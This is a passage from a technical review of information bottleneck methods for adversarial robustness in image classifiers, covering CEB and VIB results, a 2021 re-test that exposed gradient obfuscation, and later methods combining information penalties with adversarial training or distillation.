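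Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as the tighter of the two approximations. Bernhard Geiger and Fischer examined this claim in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* (2020). Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025), summarise the result as showing that CEB's bound is tighter under certain conditions but not in general. Calculating the residual with the class-specific reference also requires the label, so to detect unfamiliar inputs Fischer had to fit a separate reference without labels and use the ordinary rate.

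### Results that seemed to beat adversarial training

Fischer first compared CEB with VIB on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The 60 networks had the same architecture and training settings, apart from the objective and ρ. CEB networks were more accurate than VIB networks at every ρ. They were also more robust to PGD attacks designed to make the network classify images as trousers. Robustness rose as ρ fell, although lowering ρ from 0 to −1 added little robustness and greatly reduced accuracy.

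At ρ = 0, the measured information converged to 2.3 nats for both methods, as the criterion predicts. The measurement was a lower bound on I(X;Z), so the codes may have held more information. Fischer also trained networks on the same pictures with random labels. Ordinary networks began to memorise the labels after about 40 passes through the data, while CEB and VIB networks with ρ below 6 had learned nothing after 100. This is good evidence that the penalty limits memorisation.

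Fischer and Alemi then used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They trained 25 wide residual networks, a standard design with shortcuts around some of its layers, each with a different target ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. They started each network at ρ = 100 and lowered ρ to the target during training, since networks that start with strong compression often fail to learn. Even so, all eight networks with a target ρ below 1 collapsed to chance accuracy. Fischer and Alemi attribute this to a lack of capacity, because larger networks could train at lower ρ.

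Aleksander Madry and colleagues built the comparison network using adversarial training, in which each step first attacks the current network and then trains it to classify the altered images correctly. The l∞ attack below could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under PGD, l∞ | Accuracy under PGD, l2 |
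|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| CEB, ρ of 1 or more | 93.9–95.1% | Many above the adversarially trained network | Over 80% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | About 46% | 45.7% |

Many CEB networks beat the adversarially trained network on the kind of attack it had been trained against. They also classified normal images about as accurately as the ordinary network did, whereas adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of Madry's network by about eight percentage points. Robustness again rose as ρ fell. On these figures, CEB looked like a better defence than adversarial training.

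The results depended heavily on batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch of images. Fischer and Alemi had removed it from the main networks. CEB networks of the same design that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the l∞ attack, although a lower ρ still helped. Batch normalisation isn't part of the information penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the main networks' robustness.

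The l2 column is also odd, because an undefended network scored 66%, well above the adversarially trained network. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training fails to generalise to attacks it hasn't seen. The attack may instead have worked poorly against networks without adversarial training.

Fischer had considered this possibility for an earlier and larger CEB network, which reached 97.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fischer tested it on adversarial images made to fool two other networks, and it resisted these even better than direct attacks. Such transfer attacks don't use the target's gradients, so Fischer concluded that misleading gradients did not explain the network's robustness.

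The conclusion doesn't follow, because adversarial images made for one network often fail to fool another, even one that isn't robust. One of the two source networks was also a CEB network, and if its gradients were misleading, the images it produced would have been poor attacks to begin with.

### The 2021 re-test

Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, tested VIB and CEB networks against a series of stronger attacks. They trained ten networks at each setting, each from a different random seed, which showed how much the results varied by chance.

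They first attacked the VIB digit classifiers with the fast gradient sign method. As in the original experiments, the VIB networks did much better than the ordinary network. But some had accuracy above 10% at an l∞ limit of 0.5, which should be impossible against a competent attack. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that limit can turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which will be right about one time in ten. Following the gradients had produced changes less effective than erasing the picture.

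Korshunova and colleagues next attacked VIB networks with β = 0.01, using PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.2. Accuracy fell to zero as they increased the number of random starting points. With a limit of 0.1 and enough starting points, VIB networks did worse than the ordinary network.

Restarts can make a large difference when successful attacks exist but are hard to find. Suppose each random start has a 5% chance of leading to a misclassification. A single start fails 95% of the time, but 100 starts all fail only 0.6% of the time. A test with one start would therefore give a robust accuracy of 95% for a network whose actual robust accuracy is close to zero.

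On CIFAR-10, they trained CEB networks based on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, and first attacked them with 20 steps of PGD from one starting point. Under this attack, some ordinary networks with no defence beat the 45.8% accuracy that Madry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. This is perhaps the clearest sign that the attack was inadequate, since researchers don't expect ordinary training to make a network robust.

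The final test combined three attacks, again with a limit of 8/255. Two were versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that is less sensitive to the choice of settings, each with five restarts of 100 steps. The third was MultiTargeted, with ten restarts of 200 steps. An image that survived all three had gone through at least 3,000 gradient steps, compared with 20 in the first test.

Every ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The best CEB network, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8% accuracy. Results varied widely between seeds at the same ρ, even after Korshunova and colleagues excluded the runs that had collapsed during training. For comparison, a method that combines a bottleneck with adversarial training keeps about 52% accuracy under a similar set of attacks (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck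 Distillation*).

Korshunova and colleagues describe their evidence on whether CEB gives some protection as inconclusive. Some CEB networks did significantly better than the ordinary network under the strongest attack. The remaining 15.8% may be real, or a stronger attack might remove it. The re-test also used a different architecture from Fischer and Alemi's, so it did not attack the original networks. But the claim that CEB alone rivals adversarial training is no longer supported, because it relied on an attack that also made undefended networks look robust.

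### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient obfuscation means that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit, but attacks that follow the gradient don't find them. The loss may be so jagged that the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. Or the loss may be almost flat around the image, so the gradient gives the attack little guidance.

Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for their best CEB network and found large flat regions. Adversarially trained networks typically have smooth, sloping loss surfaces. The plots also suggested that CEB networks might be robust only to much smaller changes than the 8/255 limit.

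Overconfidence can produce such flat regions. If the network's score for the right class exceeds the next-highest score by m, the cross-entropy is roughly e^(−m), and its slope with respect to the scores is about the same size. At m = 5 the slope is about 0.007, and at m = 50 it is about 2 × 10⁻²². PGD under an l∞ limit uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small slope is not necessarily a problem, but when the slope is as small as 10⁻²², rounding errors can determine the signs.

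The stronger attacks, MultiTargeted and one version of AutoPGD, avoid this by using the differences between class scores. These differences still change when the probabilities are almost fixed at 0 and 1, so high confidence alone does not protect a network against these attacks.

The CEB loss may encourage this kind of confidence. It penalises the distance between an image's code and the mean of its own class, but not the distance between the means of different classes. Training can therefore reduce the cross-entropy by moving the class means further apart, without increasing the residual information. This can't be the whole explanation, because VIB penalises codes far from the centre, yet the attacks also gave misleading results on VIB networks.

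### Why low mutual information does not make a network robust

Even a perfectly trained bottleneck could be fragile. Suppose each input has two features. The first, x₁, lies between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other. The second, x₂, is always exactly 0 in the data. Compare two codes, each of which is a single bit:

- code A is the sign of x₁;
- code B is the sign of x₁ + 1,000x₂.

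x₂ is 0 throughout the data, so the two codes are identical there. Both classify every input correctly and carry exactly 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label. Both meet Fischer's criterion, with no residual information.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.01. The attacker can't change code A, because x₁ is always at least 1 away from zero, but can change code B for every input. Lowering x₂ by 0.01 subtracts 10 from the sum, which makes it negative for every input in the first class, and raising x₂ does the reverse for the second. The robust accuracy is 100% for code A and 0% for code B.

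Mutual information cannot distinguish these codes because it depends only on how inputs and codes occur together in the data. The attacker uses inputs that don't occur in the data, and the penalty doesn't constrain what the network does with them. Korshunova and colleagues describe the network as free to choose where to place its decision boundaries. Accuracy on normal data doesn't distinguish the codes either, because both score 100%.

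The example also bears on Fischer's hypothesis that compression forces an attacker to change unimportant features much more. The feature x₂ doesn't help predict the label, yet an attacker needs to change it by only a tiny amount. Compression doesn't push the network to ignore x₂, because a feature that never varies contributes nothing to I(X;Z). Images have many directions in which they barely vary. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in almost every picture, so we can learn very little from the training data about what a network will do if someone brightens them.

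Training may still favour codes like A for other reasons, such as a preference for simple functions. Korshunova and colleagues tested this on a problem where the ideal code is obvious. The problem again has two features and two equally common classes. The first feature is uniform between 0 and 10 for the first class and between −10 and 0 for the second, so its sign always gives the label. The second feature lies between 0 and 1 for 90% of the first class and between −1 and 0 for the other 10%, with the signs reversed for the second class.

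A classifier needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature. The sign of the second feature carries only 0.53 bits about the label, and an attacker can reverse it with a change of at most 1. An ideal bottleneck would therefore ignore the second feature, but the trained VIB classifier did not. When Korshunova and colleagues tested it on inputs whose second feature pointed to the wrong class, it made errors that a classifier using only the first feature would have avoided. They suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the VIB loss, but do not establish which was responsible.

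Compression did appear to help on another artificial problem, designed by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are each only weakly related to the label, but together they predict it almost perfectly. A small change to each of the 100 reverses their combined evidence, so a robust classifier should rely on the single strong feature. The VIB network was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but only with its noise switched on at test time. It also became less accurate on normal inputs. Compression can thus favour robust features when they also take the fewest bits to encode, but this is not guaranteed for real images.

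Korshunova and colleagues point to a similar diagnosis for autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Taylan Cemgil and colleagues attributed the fragility of one such model to an objective that doesn't control the encoder's behaviour away from the training data. Fixing this requires a smooth encoder, one that gives nearby inputs nearby codes, and a stronger penalty alone isn't enough.

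### The results on ImageNet and on corrupted photographs

Fischer and Alemi also trained 86 networks on ImageNet. Six were ordinary, 60 used CEB, and 20 used a variant of CEB whose classifier works directly from the class references. Fischer and Alemi varied the networks' depth and width, the value of ρ (from 1 to 10), and whether training used AutoAugment, a set of automatic distortions that add variety to the training images.

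Besides adversarial attacks, they tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression, at five strengths each. The usual summary score is the network's errors on each corruption divided by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and averaged over all the corruptions. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs that exploit common weaknesses of image classifiers.

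In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary network and the second is for CEB.

| Network | Error on normal images | Corruption score | Error on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 24.0% → 22.8% | 77.0 → 72.0 | 96.8% → 94.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% → 21.9% | 64.4 → 62.1 | 94.2% → 92.0% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 21.8% → 20.2% | 62.0 → 57.8 | 89.8% → 88.1% |
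| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 22.4% → 21.6% | 71.9 → 65.7 | 93.4% → 91.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.7% → 19.9% | 57.4 → 55.0 | 87.1% → 86.5% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7% → 19.3% | 57.8 → 53.2 | 84.6% → 82.0% |

CEB had the lower error in 89 of the 90 comparisons across the six networks and 15 corruptions. The exception was the contrast corruption on the standard ResNet-152, where CEB's error was 0.1 percentage points higher.

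The 2021 re-test did not cover these results on corrupted images, and its criticism does not apply to them. Every network is tested on the same images, which are made without using any network's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot inflate the scores.

The gains are modest, though. Fischer and Alemi tried ten values of ρ, chose the CEB network with the best accuracy on normal images, and compared it with a single ordinary network, so some of the improvement on normal images may come from picking the best of ten. The improvement on corrupted images is harder to explain this way, because it was often much larger. For the ResNet-152 without AutoAugment, for example, the average error fell by 0.8 percentage points on normal images and by 4.9 on corrupted ones.

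CEB also helped less when training already included distortions. At standard width, it improved the corruption score by 5 to 6 points without AutoAugment and by a little over 2 with it. AutoAugment alone improved the ordinary ResNet-50's score by 12.6 points. For ordinary image damage, CEB is a useful addition to data augmentation but not a substitute for it.

The adversarial results on ImageNet need more caution, because Fischer and Alemi used the same kind of short attack that later proved unreliable on CIFAR-10. They ran 10-step PGD attacks that tried to produce a randomly chosen label. Under the l2 attack, the ResNet-50 without AutoAugment improved from 0.3% to 19.8% accuracy. Under the l∞ attack, the ResNet-152 networks improved from below 1% to between 16% and 21%.

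The l∞ figures for the smaller networks also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Fischer and Alemi reported that a 20-step attack reduced the accuracy of the CEB ResNet-50 trained without AutoAugment to 0.6%. The published version reports 9.0% with 10 steps. The number of steps may not be the only difference, but such a large change is a reason not to rely on either figure. The larger networks' scores barely changed.

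### Evidence since the re-test

Korshunova and colleagues asked that future work on bottlenecks include basic checks for gradient obfuscation. Later studies have often reported robustness without running the attacks that exposed the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024), Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues tested networks that compress images before sending them over a communication link. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 by 87 percentage points. With a bottleneck near the end of the network, accuracy fell by only 7 points.

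The one-step fast gradient sign method, however, reduced the bottleneck network's accuracy by 40 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes many steps and has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it should eventually fool almost any classifier. It did more damage than the one-step attack to the ordinary network but far less to the bottleneck network. The comparison isn't exact because the attacks made changes of different sizes, but it suggests that the Carlini–Wagner search stalled or stopped at changes that were too small, rather than that the bottleneck network was robust.

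Weingarten and colleagues compared VIB, CEB and their own variant on ImageNet photographs and film reviews, with five runs at each setting. The compressed networks mostly lost some accuracy on normal inputs but resisted attacks much better than ordinary networks. The attacks on photographs were the fast gradient sign method and Carlini–Wagner, the same two as in the original VIB paper. Weingarten and colleagues left PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for future work. Their results replicate the original pattern but can't show whether it reflects real robustness.

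In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) examined whether the compression term tracks vulnerability to attack. They trained small networks on MNIST while attacking every training image with the fast gradient sign method, at perturbation limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The weakest attack hardly affected training and the strongest severely disrupted it, but the standard compression term, I(X;Z), was nearly the same at all three strengths. Their proposed alternative, based on how much each feature reveals on its own, stayed high under the strongest attack and fell quickly when training went well.

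This is only weak evidence against bottleneck training. The networks were deterministic and had no information penalty, and Westphal and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) by sorting the outputs of the last hidden layer into 30 bins. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that such an estimate mostly reflects how tightly the codes cluster. The rate of a VIB network might behave differently. Still, the binned estimate hardly changed between an attack that did almost nothing and one that wrecked the training, and anyone who wants to use it as a measure of robustness would have to explain why.

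## Information penalties combined with adversarial training

After the 2021 re-test, adversarial training was still clearly the stronger defence. It is easy to combine with an information penalty by adding the penalty to the loss when training on attacked images. Several groups have done this and typically report gains of a few percentage points in robust accuracy. Gains that small may come from the penalty, but also from a weak attack or a poorly trained network in the comparison.

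Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with an l∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The most useful figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. AutoAttack combines two versions of AutoPGD with FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified image. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other attacks to fail.

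### HSIC as a substitute for mutual information

*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) applies a bottleneck penalty to ordinary networks without noise. Mutual information is hard to compute for such networks, and usually infinite, so the paper instead uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures whether pairs of images that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another.

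The calculation starts with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. A kernel implicitly turns each item into a long list of features, and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the features of one variable and those of the other. With Gaussian kernels it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

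On a batch of m images, HSIC takes three steps:

1. Compute the m × m table K of similarities between the inputs, and the table L of similarities between their representations.
2. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column means from every entry and adding back the overall mean.
3. Multiply the centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (m − 1)².

Suppose a batch contains a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. HSIC compares two 4 × 4 tables of similarities between these images, one based on their labels and the other on the network's features. In the label table, two images have similarity 1 if they show the same animal and 0 otherwise, so every entry is ½ or −½ after centring. If the features also group the images by animal, the two centred tables agree in all 16 entries, and HSIC is 16 × ¼ / 9 = 0.44. If the features group the images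 by setting instead, the tables agree in eight entries and disagree in eight, and HSIC is 0.

HSIC is finite for deterministic networks and can be estimated without a second network. But it isn't measured in bits, and it depends on the scale of the layer's outputs. Halving all the outputs leaves their mutual information with the input unchanged, but raises the Gaussian similarity of two outputs that were one kernel width (σ) apart from 0.61 to 0.88. If the outputs keep shrinking and σ doesn't, all the similarities approach 1 and HSIC approaches zero. A low HSIC therefore doesn't show that a layer has discarded information, and the theorems about mutual information don't apply to HSIC.

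### The IB-RAR loss and its mask

With β as the compression strength and γ as the weight on the label term, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy + β Σ HSIC(X, T_l) − γ Σ HSIC(Y, T_l),

where T_l is the output of layer l and the sums run over the chosen layers. The β term discourages features that reproduce the similarities between the input images, and the γ term encourages features that group images by class. Xu and colleagues say that they set β to a tenth of γ, but the values they list for the experiments are the other way round, so it is unclear which they used.

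The adversarial training version computes the cross-entropy on attacked images and the HSIC terms on the original ones. Computing the HSIC terms on attacked images instead gave similar or better results against PGD but worse ones against other attacks.

They chose the layers by experiment. For each block of layers in VGG16, an older convolutional network, they trained a separate copy with the penalty on that block and attacked it with PGD. Penalising any one of the first four convolutional blocks gave a robust accuracy below 0.1%. Penalising the last convolutional block gave 8.25%, and the two fully connected layers after it gave 9.85% and 3.27%. Penalising those three together worked much better than penalising any one of them, and better than penalising every layer.

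The method also masks some channels of the last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some pattern across the image. Xu and colleagues compute the HSIC between each channel and the labels, then set the 5% of channels with the lowest values to zero. The idea is that a channel that depends little on the label can only help an attacker.

### What IB-RAR adds to adversarial training

Xu and colleagues added their method to three kinds of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training uses PGD examples. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after an attack. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. They then attacked the networks with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, FAB, the fast gradient sign method and a multi-step variant of it called NIFGSM.

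The headline gain of 3.07 percentage points is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the three training methods and five attacks. The published accuracies give very different averages for the other networks:

| Network and data | Average gain, all five attacks | Average gain, PGD only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3.07 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.48 |
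| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 5.78 | 8.91 |

On ResNet-18, nearly all of the gain came from the combination with MART. With the other two training methods, the gain averaged 0.23 points, which could easily be chance given three runs per result.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also seems to have failed on ResNet-18. It reduced the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained network only from 75.05% to 74.09%, while the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced it to 48.60%. The network had no information penalty, so the problem is probably the attack or its settings.

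Without adversarial training, VGG16 with IB-RAR kept 35.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.10% for an ordinary network. Both parts of the method were necessary, as the loss without the mask gave 12.39% and the mask without the loss gave 0.16%. Removing only the loss's compression term reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.06%, while removing only its label term reduced accuracy on normal images to 41.69%. ResNet-18 with the full method kept only 5.37% under PGD, so the result also depended on the architecture.

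These attacks could not rule out gradient obfuscation, because all five follow gradients. Xu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which PGD maximises the whole IB-RAR loss instead of the cross-entropy. Ten steps of this attack reduced accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%, but 100 steps reduced it only to 22.64%. More steps should normally help an attacker, so this result is a standard warning sign that the gradients are misleading. Xu and colleagues conclude that IB-RAR is robust to the adaptive attack, but the ten-step version more than halved its accuracy, and a stronger attack might well reduce it further.

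The evidence is better for the adversarially trained VGG16. Under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, its accuracy was 44.60% with IB-RAR and 42.01% without it, and the adaptive attack was no more effective. The improvement may be real, but without AutoAttack results it is hard to say how much of it would remain under that attack.

### Separating the image from the attack

An attacked image is the original image X plus the attacker's change N. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that a network's output Z should depend on X and not on N. They train the network to raise I(X;Z), which they call the natural mutual information, and to lower I(N;Z), which they call the adversarial mutual information.

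They justify the split with an approximation:

I(X+N; Z) ≈ I(X;Z) + I(N;Z).

The exact formula also subtracts the information about the output that the image and the change share. Zhou and colleagues assume that this overlap is small, because a right output is driven by the image and a wrong one by the change.

The assumption is doubtful because an attacker computes the change from the image. If the image fully determines the change, any information the change contains about the output is already in the image, so the overlap equals all of I(N;Z). The approximation then counts the adversarial information twice. PGD's random starting point weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. The method could still work in practice, since training doesn't require the two quantities to add up.

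To estimate mutual information, they build on methods that train a network T to score pairs of images and outputs. For any such network,

I(X;Z) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log (average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

A matched pair is an image with its own output, and a mismatched pair is an image with a different image's output. If the network T gives every pair the same score, the right-hand side is zero, which is uninformative. Training T to recognise matched pairs raises the right-hand side. Zhou and colleagues use a variant called local Deep InfoMax, which compares the output with features of small patches of the image.

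A natural estimator trained on the outputs for clean images and an adversarial estimator trained on the outputs for attacked images gave estimates that barely distinguished the two kinds of image. The training was therefore changed so that the natural estimator learned to give high values for clean images and low values for attacked ones, and the adversarial estimator learned the reverse. Both used only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

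This change makes the estimators more useful for training, but their values now measure how much an output resembles the output for a clean image (the natural score) or an attacked image (the adversarial score), rather than mutual information. These scores are closer to what a detector computes. The classifier then trains on attacked images with an additional loss that raises the natural score, lowers the adversarial score and keeps both close to their values for the clean image.

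On ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 42.38% to 44.79%. Zhou and colleagues report this 2.41-point increase as a gain of 5.69%, which is relative to the baseline. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 39.01% to 39.26%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for each figure. Adding the method to TRADES and MART raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.68 and 0.46 points, respectively. These gains are also small, although every comparison on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet showed a gain.

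The clearest result comes from a simpler method that raises the total mutual information between attacked images and outputs, without separating information about the original image from information about the change made by the attack. It scored 36.05% under AutoAttack, about three points below adversarial training alone. This supports the argument that making outputs more informative about attacked images can also make them more informative about the attack.

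### Weighting images by uncertainty, and matching predictions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, start from the observation that images with high estimated mutual information between input and representation are easier to attack. Their method therefore works harder on those images. For an image x and its attacked version x′, the loss is

cross-entropy on x′ + 2.5 · H(p(x)) · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − 0.2 · H(p(x′)),

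where p is the list of predicted class probabilities and H is its entropy. If the network is uncertain about the clean image, the middle term penalises any difference between the two predictions more heavily.

InfoAT uses entropy as a stand-in for mutual information, but its derivation confuses two kinds of entropy. The bound uses the entropy of the predicted classes over the whole data set, whereas the loss uses the entropy of the class probabilities for a single image. These can move in opposite directions. If a network is certain about every image and predicts all ten classes equally often, each prediction has zero entropy, yet the predicted class carries 3.32 bits about the input. If it instead gives every class a probability of 10% on every image, each prediction has 3.32 bits of entropy, but a class drawn from those probabilities carries no information about the input. InfoAT is better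 understood as a way to concentrate on uncertain images than as a bottleneck.

The tests of InfoAT were thorough and included gradient-free attacks. On ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, InfoAT reached 57.95% accuracy and TRADES 53.92%, a difference of 4.03 points. InfoAT's lead was only 0.08 points under AutoAttack, so the PGD results alone would overstate the improvement.

A related method penalises differences between predictions directly. Atsague, Fakorede and Tian (2021), in *A Mutual Information Regularization for Adversarial Training*, use the mutual information between the predictions for clean and attacked images, together with the mean absolute difference between their class scores. The difference term is needed because mutual information can be high even when the predictions disagree. For example, if an attack turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, each prediction would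 still determine the other. Atsague et al. report better robustness than earlier methods.

### Distillation from one teacher or two

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Huafeng Kuang and colleagues introduced information bottleneck distillation in 2023, using an adversarially trained teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked images, and a second loss term penalises the squared distance between the two networks' internal features. Learned weights, called attention, determine which student layers should match which teacher layers.

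The feature term replaces the compression penalty. As in the simple version of CEB, it is a squared distance from a reference code, but CEB uses the same reference for every image in a class, while this method uses the teacher's code for each image. A student that copies the teacher perfectly therefore has zero penalty, however much information the teacher retains. This means the term doesn't limit I(X;Z), and the method provides less compression than its name implies.

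In July 2026, Takahashi and colleagues added a second teacher trained only on clean images, hoping to recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses. They tested two designs:

- In double distillation, the student learns the clean teacher's probabilities on clean images and the robust teacher's on attacked images. It copies internal features only from the robust teacher.
- In joint distillation, the student also copies the clean teacher's features on clean images.

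The student was a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, and each teacher was a wide residual network with 46 million. Takahashi and colleagues compared methods by the harmonic mean of accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack, which is low if either accuracy is low. The table also includes HBaR, which penalises HSIC at every layer, and RSLAD, which distils a robust teacher without a bottleneck term.

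| Method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 60.74 |
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 62.35 |
| HBaR | 85.07% | 49.75% | 62.78 |
| InfoAT | 83.99% | 49.78% | 62.51 |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 63.67 |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | 83.62% | 51.78% | 63.96 |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.02 |
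| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.16 |

(The harmonic means for HBaR and RSLAD follow from the accuracies in the table; the published values are 62.86 and 62.91.)

Joint distillation beats standard adversarial training by 4.13 points under AutoAttack, but RSLAD already gains 3.73 points over the same baseline, so most of the improvement seems to come from the robust teacher. HBaR is the method most similar to IB-RAR that has an AutoAttack result, so its results also help in judging IB-RAR. HBaR matches TRADES in robust accuracy and beats it by about 1.6 points on normal images, so an HSIC penalty may improve ordinary accuracy more than robustness.

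The second teacher's advantage is even smaller and depends on the settings. The comparison in the table gives attacked images 90% of the weight in the loss. With 85%, the one-teacher method reaches a harmonic mean of 64.19, just above the best result for either new method. Removing the attention weights raised the one-teacher method's AutoAttack accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93% in the same training setup, while joint distillation fell to 51.36%. Differences this small are probably within the variation between training runs.

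The second teacher improves accuracy on normal images by about 0.4 points in the main comparison. The benefit grows with the size of the student. At 21 million parameters, joint distillation scored 85.08% on normal images against 83.93% for the one-teacher method, with nearly equal AutoAttack accuracy. At 1 million parameters, its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.74 points lower. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on normal images rose by 1.17 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.25. Training takes about one and a half times as long as the one-teacher method's 260 minutes, which is a lot of extra time for these gains.

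### Spiking networks

The neurons of a spiking network communicate in discrete pulses over several time steps, which can save energy on specialised chips. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) trains such networks with a penalty on I(X;Z|Y) and no adversarial training. The penalty closely follows CEB, with a learned Gaussian reference for each class.

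With four time steps, the network kept 26.65% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary spiking network. Its accuracy on normal images fell by about three points. With eight time steps, its robust accuracy was only 16.09%.

Gradient obfuscation is a particular concern here. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and gradient-based attacks have to use a smooth approximation. An attack may fail only because the approximation was poor. Zha and colleagues ran no gradient-free attack, and they sensibly don't claim that their method replaces adversarial training.

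The results on random noise don't have this problem. Under strong Gaussian noise, accuracy was 81.78% with the conditional penalty, 81.44% with a VIB penalty and 78.48% with neither. Compression improved accuracy, but making the penalty conditional added little. Zha and colleagues also estimate that their network uses 24.9% less energy per image than one without a penalty, because its neurons fire less often.

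### Raising information about the label

In *Cross-Entropy Regularization with Mutual Information in Training CNNs*, Zaugg, Ingold and colleagues (2025) try to raise a different quantity, I(Y;Ŷ), the mutual information between the true label and the network's prediction, to reduce overfitting. They don't test adversarial attacks.

Their estimator also starts from a table of similarities within a batch. They scale the table so that its diagonal sums to 1, then compute an entropy from its eigenvalues almost as Shannon entropy is computed from probabilities. Multiplying two tables entry by entry and rescaling gives a joint entropy, and the mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. For the four cats and dogs, the tables of labels and predictions each have an entropy of 1 bit. If the predictions group the images by animal, the joint entropy is also 1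 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they group the images by setting, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

The gradient of this estimate vanishes at the start of training, so Zaugg and colleagues begin with cross-entropy alone and shift gradually to mutual information:

loss = f · cross-entropy − (1 − f) · I(Y;Ŷ), with f = 1/√(1 + epoch).

After 99 epochs (passes through the training data), cross-entropy has only a tenth of the weight. Some cross-entropy is useful throughout training, because a network that always swaps 3s and 7s has the same I(Y;Ŷ) as a perfect one.

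The experiments used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, trained on 5,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With cross-entropy alone, ResNet-18's test loss stayed above its training loss, but with the combined loss, the two nearly coincided. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the combined loss reduces overfitting, since a smaller gap between losses doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors on new images.

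There is also little reason to expect this method to make a network robust. I(Y;Ŷ) depends only on the predictions for normal images, so a network can maximise it and still misclassify every attacked image. The IB-RAR experiments are consistent with this. The network trained with only the label term classified 91.50% of normal images correctly, but almost none under PGD.

### Comparison with the best robust accuracy

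The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy, using the AutoAttack result unless another attack has produced a lower one. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about 22 points higher than joint distillation, and an accuracy of 93.68% on normal images. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%, compared with 29.04% for one-teacher bottleneck distillation.

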